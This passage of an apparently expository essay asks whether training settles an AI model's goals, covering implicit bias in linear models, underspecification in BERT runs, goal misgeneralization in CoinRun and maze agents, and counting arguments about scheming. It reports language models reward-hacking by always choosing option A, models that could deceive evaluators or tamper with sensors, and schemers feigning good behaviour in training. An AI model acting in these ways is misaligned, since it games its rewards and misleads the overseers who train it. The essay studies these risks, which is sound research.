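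One new example was enough because the original data left only one direction open. In a similar model with a million weights, each new example can close off at most one more direction, so 1,000 examples would leave at least 999,000 open. Many of those might never matter in practice, but we can't tell from the loss which ones do.

The scale of a feature also affects which weights training finds. Suppose the distinguishing example is again missing, but the second feature is three times as large, so that x1 = x, x2 = 3x and the target is still x. The output is now three times as sensitive to w2 as to w1, so each update moves w2 three times as far. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.1, 0.3). In training, 10% of the output comes from happiness and 90% from the button. For a happy user who doesn't press the button, the output is only 0.1. The developer could cause this just by recording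 a press as 3 instead of 1.

### Why those weights and not others

These end points follow from a general result about linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Such a model can have many solutions with zero loss. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that if gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the zero-loss solution closest to where it started. This holds when the loss has a single best output for each example, as the squared loss does.

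Each update for a linear model is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the error. The weights can therefore move only in directions that are combinations of the training inputs. When x1 = x2 in every example, the only such direction is (1, 1), so every update changes both weights equally. From any given start, only one zero-loss solution can be reached this way, and it is the one nearest the start.

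When training starts at zero, the nearest solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. For the first data set, the sum is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), 1 for (1, 0) and 13 for (3, −2). For other starts, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives a formula in which the final weights are the minimum-norm solution plus the part of the starting weights that training on the data can't change. The start (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1), so all of it remains, and adding it to (0.5, 0.5) gives (1.5, −0.5). For the start (3, −2), the part that remains is (2.5, −2.5), and adding it to (0.5, 0.5) gives (3, −2) again.

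Gunasekar and colleagues also found that step size and batch size don't affect where gradient descent ends in this setting, so a developer can't use them to choose between happiness and the button. Some other optimizers reach different solutions from the same data and starting point, and for a few of those the step size does matter.

The developer can at least keep the outcome from depending on arbitrary starting weights. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) states that a suitable choice of starting weights guarantees the minimum-norm solution. A small penalty on the squared weights has nearly the same effect from any start, as the textbook proves. But when the two features are equal, both remedies give weights at or very near (0.5, 0.5), whichever goal the developer has. A preference for small weights may help a model predict well, but it has nothing to do with users.

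Real networks are not linear in their weights, though the textbook explains that they behave more nearly so as they get wider. Its analysis also covers linear models with more elaborate features, and shows that the starting weights can affect a trained model's output only on inputs whose features are not linear combinations of the training ones. In the two-weight model, they can affect the output for (1, 0) but not for (5, 5), which all three models in the table rate at 5. Experiments are needed to find out which solutions ordinary large networks tend to reach.

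### One score per attempt

In reinforcement learning, a reward for each answer takes the place of a target. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic form of the update, called the policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log P(answer | prompt)

P is the probability that the model gave to the answer it produced. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient of log P makes that answer more likely. A is a single number for how good the answer was, and developers often calculate it as the answer's reward minus the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The developer's intention has to reach the weights through A and the choice of prompts.

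When a model acts over several steps, the probability of what happens depends on the model's choices and on how the world responds to them. Lambert's derivation shows that the terms for the world's response don't contain the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. This lets a developer train a model to please people without first writing down what pleases them, but it also means that the optimization is white-box only up to the network's output. The program calculates how each weight affected the chance of a certain answer, but not why the person liked it.

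Credit assignment is also rougher than in supervised learning. Several popular algorithms give the same score, A, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. If an answer of 10,000 tokens fails because of one slip, the update also pushes against the other 9,999, and training has to average over many answers to separate the good parts from the bad. Proximal Policy Optimization, which developers used in early RLHF, trains a second network to estimate a separate score for each token.

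A reward that only records success or failure carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when the result is predictable, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time averages about 0.08 bits per attempt. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens for that one reward, as the essay *bits per sample* points out, whereas in pretraining every token provides a signal.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how much information rewards can carry in training. In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards held at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 5.3 million attempts in training, so by the same calculation its rewards held at most about 660 kilobytes.

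The researchers inferred that reinforcement learning shouldn't need to adjust many weights. They tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the smallest set of added weights numbered 3 million, about one for every 2,700 original weights. After reinforcement learning, this version did as well on two sets of mathematics problems as a model in which training could change every weight.

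This experiment measured skill at mathematics, so it doesn't show what the models would pursue elsewhere. But it counts against an argument that rests on how many weights an optimizer can change, since cutting that number by more than 99.9% made no visible difference. The number of trainable weights did matter when there was more to learn. Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell behind in supervised training on data sets too large for the added weights to absorb.

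### What the bits are about

Human preference labels also carry little information. Suppose people compare 100,000 pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. Each label is a choice between two options, so it holds at most one bit. Together the labels hold at most 12.5 kilobytes, or one sixty-thousandth of the capacity of the human genome. The answers contain far more information, but if two developers show people the same pairs, only the labels can carry the difference between their intentions.

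Preference labels give developers a much narrower channel than natural selection had, but that alone does not rule out control. Developers start with a network that already has a great many concepts, and choosing among them takes very little information, since thirty bits are enough to pick one item out of a billion.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation of this kind for the success of reinforcement learning in language models. Each attempt provides very little information, yet a model can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or thousand steps. According to the post, this is possible because every bit of reward concerns success, while pretraining provides many more bits but most concern details irrelevant to the task. Reinforcement learning works only if the model is already close to being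 able to do the task. It couldn't teach a network a language from scratch, and it gets very little signal if no attempt ever succeeds. Developers therefore often train a model on data similar to the task first.

The author calls this speculative. It fits the evidence on skills well, but the author assumes in a footnote that the reward is exactly what the developer wants. Without that assumption, a bit can be entirely about the reward and still not help choose a goal. If all 100,000 labels come from cases where users press the button exactly when they are happy, the labels contain no information about whether the model should pursue happy users or pressed buttons. A few hundred labels from cases where only one of the two occurs would be more useful.

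Another difficulty is that the policy gradient uses only answers the model has produced. A behaviour with a constant one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt, such as finding a way to press the button itself, would have a 73% chance of never appearing in 320,000 attempts. Even a huge penalty for that behaviour has no effect on the weights if it is never applied. Training can still make the behaviour more or less likely by accident, because other behaviours use the same weights.

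Supervised fine-tuning partly avoids this problem. The developer can write an example of the right response to a rare situation instead of waiting for the model to produce one, but someone first has to think of the situation.

### Choosing the examples and the scores

Optimists can reasonably reply that developers choose the training data and the rewards, so if two goals earn the same reward, developers can add cases that separate them. In a reply to Byrnes, Nora Belrose said it was obvious to her that complete control over what an AI sees matters a lot. She added that developers can return a model to an earlier state and run many controlled experiments, while a parent can do neither with a child. Marks agreed that developers have better control over a network's inputs and rewards than anyone has over a person's.

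The two-weight model supports this reply, since one well-chosen example was enough to give either developer exactly the model they wanted. But each developer knew both candidate goals, could create a case where the goals conflicted, and knew the right answer in that case. Developers can reward only the differences that they can produce in training and judge correctly.

Developers can often produce the difference with enough effort. For example, they could disconnect the thumbs-up button for some users, or hire people to press it while miserable. This is harder when nobody has thought of the rival goal, or when the conflict would arise only in circumstances too dangerous or expensive to stage. Developers can also test a finished model and add training examples for the cases it gets wrong.

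Marks worried about the gap between what looks good to human evaluators and what they actually want. A model might introduce subtle errors that lead evaluators to score it too highly, or tamper with the sensors evaluators rely on. Adding more cases where the two differ would make the problem worse if the same people scored them, because those are the cases they get wrong.

In the two-weight model, a consistent scoring mistake teaches the wrong goal. If the evaluator always mistakenly gives a target of 0 to the distinguishing example, a happy user who doesn't press the button, gradient descent goes from every start to (0, 1), where only the button counts, and the final loss is zero. Random mistakes mostly dilute the signal. If evaluators gave the right target nine times in ten and slipped at random otherwise, training would settle at (0.9, 0.1), which is fairly close to what the developer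 wanted.

When the intended goal and a wrong one score equally well in training, a helpful inductive bias can favour the intended goal, but it can't be relied on when the wrong goal scores better. Marks made this point against the argument that networks learn human values easily. If looking good systematically earns more reward than being good, he wrote, good priors won't save us. The one exception he allowed was stopping training before the model learns to deceive its overseers, but he wanted a stronger case that the model would be dependable enough to use by then.

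A more exact optimizer does not protect against mistakes in the scores, because it follows the mistaken scores more closely too. The same scoring rule can also affect models differently. Tricking an evaluator earns a high score only if the model does it well, so a weak model may score best by being honest, while a more capable model trained with the same evaluators and rule scores better by deceiving them.

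## Can networks that train equally well have different goals?

The model with two weights had many zero-loss solutions, which gave different outputs for a happy user who doesn't press the button. A large network has far more solutions, but some differ only in ways nobody would ever notice.

### Which differences matter

The neurons between a network's input and its output are its hidden units. Suppose a network has two of them and computes

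v1·g(u1·x) + v2·g(u2·x)

Here x is the input, the u's and v's are weights, and g is the fixed function that each hidden unit applies to what it receives. Swapping u1 with u2 and v1 with v2 changes the list of weights but leaves the sum the same for every x. Hidden units in larger networks can be reordered in the same way. A layer of 10 has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a layer of 80 has about 7 × 10¹¹⁸. Every order gives the same behaviour on every input, in training and outside it, so a developer has no reason to care which one training produces.

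Other solutions give the same answers on the training data but different answers elsewhere, which could also be harmless if the model never encounters a case where they differ. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and nearly every small black dot in its pond is a fly, so natural selection couldn't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that a frog has an exact inner goal. In their view, evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

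But a system's situation can change after selection or training, as people's did when reliable contraception became available. One reader found the remark about evolution strange, given that fertility had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. For an AI, the differences that matter are the ones that will show up in use.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Developers usually judge a model by its performance on held-out data, so they can't tell these models apart that way either.

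D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between a good score and good behaviour. As an example of such a conflict, they cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink helped to predict the diagnosis, any network with the best possible score would have to use it, and every repeat of the training should show the same defect. If the training procedure is underspecified, repeats can produce networks that behave differently. To detect this, the researchers retrained models with small changes that don't affect the ordinary score, such as a new random seed, and stress-tested them on specially chosen inputs. They found underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records.

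### A hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen measured how much such repeats can differ. They fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on a set of sentence pairs called MNLI. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

All 100 runs began with the same pretrained BERT and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier that turns BERT's output into the final answer. Training could change every weight in both BERT and the classifier.

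The runs labeled new MNLI pairs very similarly, with any two agreeing on 93% of the labels on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, there were 6,526 that every run got right and 526 that every run got wrong.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only of its words. That assumption gives the wrong answer on the HANS pairs below, where guessing would score 50%.

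| Test | Lowest score of 100 runs | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| "The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't imply "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't imply "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

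In the second and third rows, the seed made a very large difference that didn't show up in the MNLI scores. In the last row, it made almost none, because every run relied on the shortcut. Training many models and keeping the best one could have greatly improved results on swapped sentences, but not on passive ones. Underspecified training can therefore still strongly and consistently favor the wrong rule.

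Some variation between seeds is luck with the test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a different task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the study estimated that only 0.21 points reflected real differences in how well the runs would do on unlimited similar questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. Noise on this scale can't explain a range from 0% to 66%, though it could blur a comparison between two good models.

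*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found the same split in the weights of McCoy's models. The models that used grammar and the models that mostly ignored word order lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Gradient descent moves downhill, so a model that has settled in one basin is unlikely to reach the other through more training on the same data.

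McCoy and colleagues suggested using models with stronger inductive biases or training on data that covers more of the language, but they didn't try adding distinguishing examples. They also noted that children hear very different sentences yet learn much the same grammar, so a learner's biases can settle what its data leave open.

### Agents that pursued the wrong thing

BERT's task was to label sentences, so these results concern rules more than goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) studied something closer to a goal. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got through the level well, but it ran to the end instead of going for the coin. The reward had been correct in every training level. Langosco's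 group, and Rohin Shah and colleagues in the same year, called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Langosco and colleagues could prevent the failure by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, but hadn't tried smaller shares. To find out how small a share would be enough, Abdel Sadek's team built three maze games in which a simulated mouse earned rewards for a goal that usually coincided with another one. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the mouse on levels that distinguished them.

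| Game | What coincided in training | What the agent did when they came apart | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin and the end of the level | Ran to the end | 2% was enough |
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese and the top left corner | Went to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The cheese and a dish | Went to the dish | About 1% |
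| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening chests, because keys were scarce | Collected more keys than it could use | About 10% |

Below those shares, the mouse was still skilful but pursued the wrong goal. In the two-weight model, a single distinguishing example was enough because training could reduce the loss to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why a few examples may not be enough when training leaves some loss.

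They scale the rewards so that each level's total is between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly whenever the cheese is there, and it loses at most 1 in any other level. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best could therefore end with this mouse. The theorem doesn't prove that it will, because the inductive bias might favour going to the cheese anyway. The inductive bias apparently helped in the dish game, since far fewer distinguishing levels were enough.

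The researchers also tried training on the levels where the mouse had the most regret. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent earns in a level and the most any agent could have earned there. A mouse that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't. A program that picks levels with high regret will therefore pick the distinguishing levels more often, even if the developer has never thought of the wrong goal.

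A second theorem guarantees that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its reward is within the same margin of the best possible on any mixture of the game's levels. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, but ordinary training failed. The most powerful version also made altered copies of difficult levels and calculated the best possible score exactly. It worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

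That exact calculation is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. When the same method had to estimate the best possible score from what the mouse had earned so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The guarantee also assumes that the developer can train on distinguishing levels once the program finds them, and that the reward in those levels is correct, so it wouldn't help if a human evaluator made the same mistake in every such case.

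### Language models that learned to answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar ran a similar experiment on language models (*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, 2026). They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models on 1,266 of them. The models had between half a billion and 14 billion weights. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A, and in the other it could be any of the four options. The questions and options were otherwise the same, and in both versions only correct answers earned the reward for correctness.

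The test had 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. Training on questions whose correct answer was always A cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised its share of A answers from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5 1.5B picked A 99% of the time after the same training. The larger Qwen models trained on the same questions with the same rewards but mostly kept solving the problems. Solving the problems and always picking A both fit the training data, and which one a model learned depended partly on the model.

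Many of the models that picked A could still do the mathematics. On one question, a Qwen model correctly wrote that two prices differed by $2, which was option D, but then answered A. Mishra and colleagues used another language model to look for such cases. It judged that on 66% of the test questions, Qwen2.5 3B reached the right answer in its reasoning but picked a wrong option. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the written reasoning, found this in 19%. These errors resemble those of the CoinRun agent, which could get through the level but ran to the wrong place.

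The habit also spread to 50 questions on other subjects, such as biology and logic, where Qwen2.5 1.5B picked A 77% of the time, up from 27%. The researchers then asked it to choose between earning money by killing people (option A) and by honest work (option B). The always-A model chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts, compared with 4% for the original model. When the researchers swapped the options, it never chose killing. So the model preferred the option's position rather than violence, which differs from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers treat both tests as small probes, and the second is a single question.

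They then trained the always-A models for 200 more steps with the answers in varied positions. A was wrong in about three-quarters of these questions, so most were distinguishing examples. Qwen2.5 3B recovered almost completely on the mathematics test, contradicting its own correct reasoning in under 1% of cases. But two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still picked A on about 84% of the questions about other subjects, and that model chose the killing option 70% of the time. The experiment shows that a correction can work on the training task and leave the old policy in place elsewhere, though it doesn't establish a minimum number of examples.

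This was an extreme test, since few developers would make A the correct answer to every question. Mishra and colleagues also used LoRA, so training didn't change the models' original weights. Access to every weight might have changed which models learned the shortcut, but it wouldn't have changed the rewards, which were the same whether a model solved the problem or automatically chose A.

### Do the numbers favour a bad goal?

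In all of these experiments, the researchers knew about the rival goal and could test for it. Some writers have tried to draw conclusions about rival goals in general by counting them. The best-known counting argument concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later.

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). To earn a high reward, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing the task it was given. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training helps with all of them. So schemers in a sense outnumber non-schemers among the models that would earn a high reward. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument goes straight from this to the conclusion that SGD probably selects a schemer.

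Carlsmith prefers a "hazy counting argument" to that version, because SGD might actively favour models that don't scheme. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so unless there is some reason training would avoid them all, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He admits that the argument is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning falsely predicts that SGD will nearly always produce networks that overfit, meaning they learn their training examples but do badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute something fairly specific, whereas an overfitting network can give almost any answers outside the training set, so there are far more ways to overfit.

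They illustrate this with an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems. A function that gets those right can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 such functions. One picked at random would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, but the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

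Gradient descent can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a held-out set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary SGD found a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD is nothing like a random draw from the functions that fit. They also reject the hazy version of the counting argument, because one could equally say that there are lots of ways to overfit. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

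### What the critics say they are counting

Carlsmith thought it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tried training large networks, but he doubted that the good news about overfitting carries over to scheming. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Bob went to one of them on Saturday. Without more information, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Then you learn that Bob recently went golfing, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. You now know that Bob doesn't always choose the most common option, but you have learned little about his taste in food.

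Carlsmith argued that ruling out scheming would require identifying the property that makes SGD prefer networks that generalize, then showing that schemers lack it. A schemer need not overfit, because it can pursue the same goal competently both during training and afterwards. The property might be simplicity, but some people argue that a schemer's goal can be simpler than the one its developers intended. Carlsmith thought the extra thinking scheming requires would outweigh the simplicity of the goal.

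Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. They counted each function once, but a network's weights are more like a program, and many programs can compute the same function. A one-megabyte file, for example, holds 8 million bits. If a table of memorised answers fills half of it, the other half can contain any junk, so there are 2^4,000,000 possible files for that table. If a general rule takes only 1,000 bytes, the rest of the file can be filled in 2^7,992,000 ways. Counted this way, short general rules far outnumber long tables, and the argument no longer predicts overfitting.

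Counting over weights favours functions that more settings of the weights produce, even if those settings differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour, such as the order of hidden units. Hubinger thought counting over a network's weights would be legitimate, but that nobody understands the weights well enough yet to do it effectively. One of the original post's authors replied that a correct calculation would use the probabilities with which developers really pick starting weights. The author didn't consider this a counting argument, because it would no longer treat all possibilities as equally likely.

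The reply about overfitting is convincing against anyone who treats every function that fits the data as equally likely. But it mainly concerns new examples of the same kind as the training data. McCoy's 100 models all did well on such examples, so they had not overfitted in that sense, yet their scores on swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that ordinary test scores usually predict performance on somewhat different data very well. The BERT runs are an exception, and rare exceptions may matter if they concern a powerful system's goals.

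Belrose and Pope also wrote that deep learning is strongly biased toward generalizing as people want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. A critic thought they were giving the networks credit for the developers' work. When a model generalizes badly, its developers guess what was missing from the data, add it and try again. The finished products work well partly because developers have already corrected the failures they found.

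CoinRun is evidence that such corrections can be easy. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's post pointed out that an astronomical number of odd policies would fit the training levels even after the researchers had moved the coin in 2% of them. The agent learned to go for the coin instead, presumably because the odd policies are more complicated. The commenter therefore didn't think that "there are many ways to perform well in training" was the right way to reason about what networks learn.

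Another participant replied that a CoinRun agent is far too simple to scheme. A model that understood its own training could give the right answer in every distinguishing example, whatever it wanted in the long run, because that would be the best way to avoid correction. Adding examples would then not separate its goal from the intended one. This objection limits the lesson from CoinRun, but it assumes a model that already schemes, so it isn't evidence that training is likely to produce one.

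### Bertrand's paradox

In May 2026, a participant in a seminar on superintelligence used an old puzzle about circles to show what is wrong with counting goals. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge. Then choose a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? Joseph Bertrand's paradox is that there are several reasonable answers:

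- Choose the two ends of the chord at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if the second end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
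- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all its possibilities as equally likely, but the methods spread the chords differently, so "at random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the chord is chosen. The author argued that the share of bad goals likewise depends on whether one counts goals, functions, programs or weights, and that training is the process that actually makes the choice.

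The two-weight model has the same ambiguity. The weights for caring only about happiness are one of two solutions if we count the goals the developers had in mind, but one point on an infinite line if we count every pair of weights with zero loss. We can't predict from either count that training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5).

A critic answered that the choice of space hardly matters, because goals that are good for people will be a tiny fraction of almost any space unless one builds in a lot of very specific information. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author guessed that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs. Yet legs are common, because evolution selects for them. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up training that selects as reliably for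 a goal that is safe for people.

The author still thought that such counts provide some evidence and a good reason to be uncertain, though less so the further they are from how developers actually train a system. The counts do seem a fair reason not to assume that the intended goal will appear by default. Because many solutions have equally low loss, the loss doesn't determine the goal, but we can't conclude from this which goal training will produce, or even that the intended one is unlikely.

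## What decides which of the fitting solutions is learned?

Suppose a rule takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But the rule could be to return the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19, which gives the same three answers and returns 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use this puzzle in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* to show that a learner can't go beyond its examples without some preference that the examples didn't supply.

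They apply the same reasoning to natural selection. If each creature in an enormous population is born with one of these rules and dies on any day it returns the wrong number, then after three days every survivor is right about 4, 8 and 11. But if all the rules were equally common at the start, the survivors do no better than chance when a new number comes up on the fourth day. Selection only removes creatures that fail, so how the survivors respond to a new number depends on the mix of rules in the starting population.

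In neural networks, inductive bias corresponds to that starting mix. It has several sources, and developers can influence all of them to some extent.

### Sources of inductive bias

Developers fix a network's architecture, or design, before training starts. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed one small part of it, the activation function, which is the fixed curve that each hidden unit applies to its input. They trained more than 6,000 small language models with curves tuned for a particular kind of text. The tuned curves take only 128 numbers to describe, while the models had 40 to 120 million weights. Curves tuned on the model's own training data beat the standard ones on all seven data sets, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on English and computer code. Curves tuned on scrambled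 text worked very poorly, so the useful ones captured something about the structure of the text.

The model's design also affects how large the weights must be for each solution. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the example of fitting a curve with a sum of polynomials, each multiplied by a weight. With the standard set they use, a tenth-degree polynomial needs 21 times the squared weight of a constant to contribute as much on average. Starting with all weights at zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest squared weights, so it fits the data mainly with low-degree polynomials and uses higher-degree ones for what remains. Rescaling the polynomials changes this preference, although the model can still represent the same curves.

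The starting weights affect which solution is learned because training leaves some combinations of them unchanged, as in the two-weight model. Lavie and colleagues explain that in very wide networks, the overall size of the starting weights also helps determine whether training keeps the network's initial features or develops new ones for the task.

Fine-tuning starts from weights that earlier training produced, so the earlier data can determine which of the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data is learned. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and first trains on happy users who have no button. In these examples x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and the target is 1, so w1 rises to 1 and w2 stays at 0. The developer then fine-tunes the model on data in which happiness and button presses always coincide. The loss is zero from the start, so the weights stay at (1, 0). The model rates situations by happiness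 alone, even though no example in the fine-tuning data distinguishes happiness from button presses.

If the developer reverses the two stages, the same examples produce a different model. Training first goes to (0.5, 0.5), and then the examples of users without a button raise w1 to 1 while w2 stays at 0.5. Mixing all the examples would have led to (1, 0). Developers usually shuffle the data within a stage, so the random seed determines the order. Both the order of the examples and some of the starting weights varied among McCoy's 100 BERT models, so we can't tell how much each contributed to their very different scores on swapped sentences.

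The optimizer can matter even when the network, starting weights and data are the same. One example is the version of the two-weight model in which the developer records a button press as 3 instead of 1, so that x1 = x, x2 = 3x and the target is x. Three of the methods below start at (0, 0), and guessing needs no starting point.

| Optimizer | How it changes the weights | Final weights | Output for a happy user who doesn't press the button |
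|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Moves each weight in proportion to its slope | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| Adam | Scales the steps, so here both weights move equally | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| Steepest weight only | Moves whichever weight has the steeper slope | (0, 0.33) | 0 |
| Guessing | Draws both weights between −1 and 1 until the loss is almost zero | Anywhere from (−1, 0.67) to (1, 0) | Anywhere from −1 to 1 |

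All four methods can change both weights, so they could all reach the same solutions. They end at different ones because they change the weights in different ways. In a large network, the architecture might matter so much more than the optimizer that the choice of method has little effect, and researchers have run experiments to test this.

### The parameter-function map

Each setting of a network's weights makes it compute a function, a rule that gives an output for each input. Researchers call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Some functions come from far more settings than others.

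A small network with two hidden units is enough to show this. It computes v1·g(u1·x) + v2·g(u2·x), where g turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. If each of the four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 possible settings, but they produce only 13 functions. The table lists five, and the other eight are mirror images or negatives of these.

| Function | Number of settings | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
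|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| x if positive, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| The size of x, ignoring its sign | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x itself | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2x if positive, otherwise 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The second function needs only one hidden unit. Either unit can compute it, and there are five ways for the other to contribute nothing, which makes ten settings. The third and fourth functions need both units, each with exactly the right weights.

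Now suppose the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1. Fourteen settings fit it, and ten of them output 0 for x = −1. A fitting setting picked at random therefore has a 71% chance of doing so, even with no optimizer and no data about negative numbers. A developer who wanted the absolute value of x has a 14% chance of getting it.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a much more general result for deep networks whose hidden units use this same function g. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, can explain the data. A larger network, W wide and D deep, can copy it in an enormous number of slightly different ways. If we pick at random among all the large networks that fit n training examples, the chance of a wrong answer on a new example is at most roughly wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small network 10 wide and 3 deep and a large one 1,000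 wide and 10 deep, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. So even picking at random among the networks that fit, which Madhow and Wang call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, can generalize well.

Their theorem concerns new examples from the same source as the training data. If happiness and button presses always coincide in that source, the theorem gives no reason to expect the network to track one rather than the other.

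### A million networks against a random draw

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a common view that gradient-based training itself causes the preference for solutions that generalize. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the rival view that the map from parameters to functions accounts for most of this preference. They compared how often SGD finds each function with how often random weight settings that fit the training data produce it.

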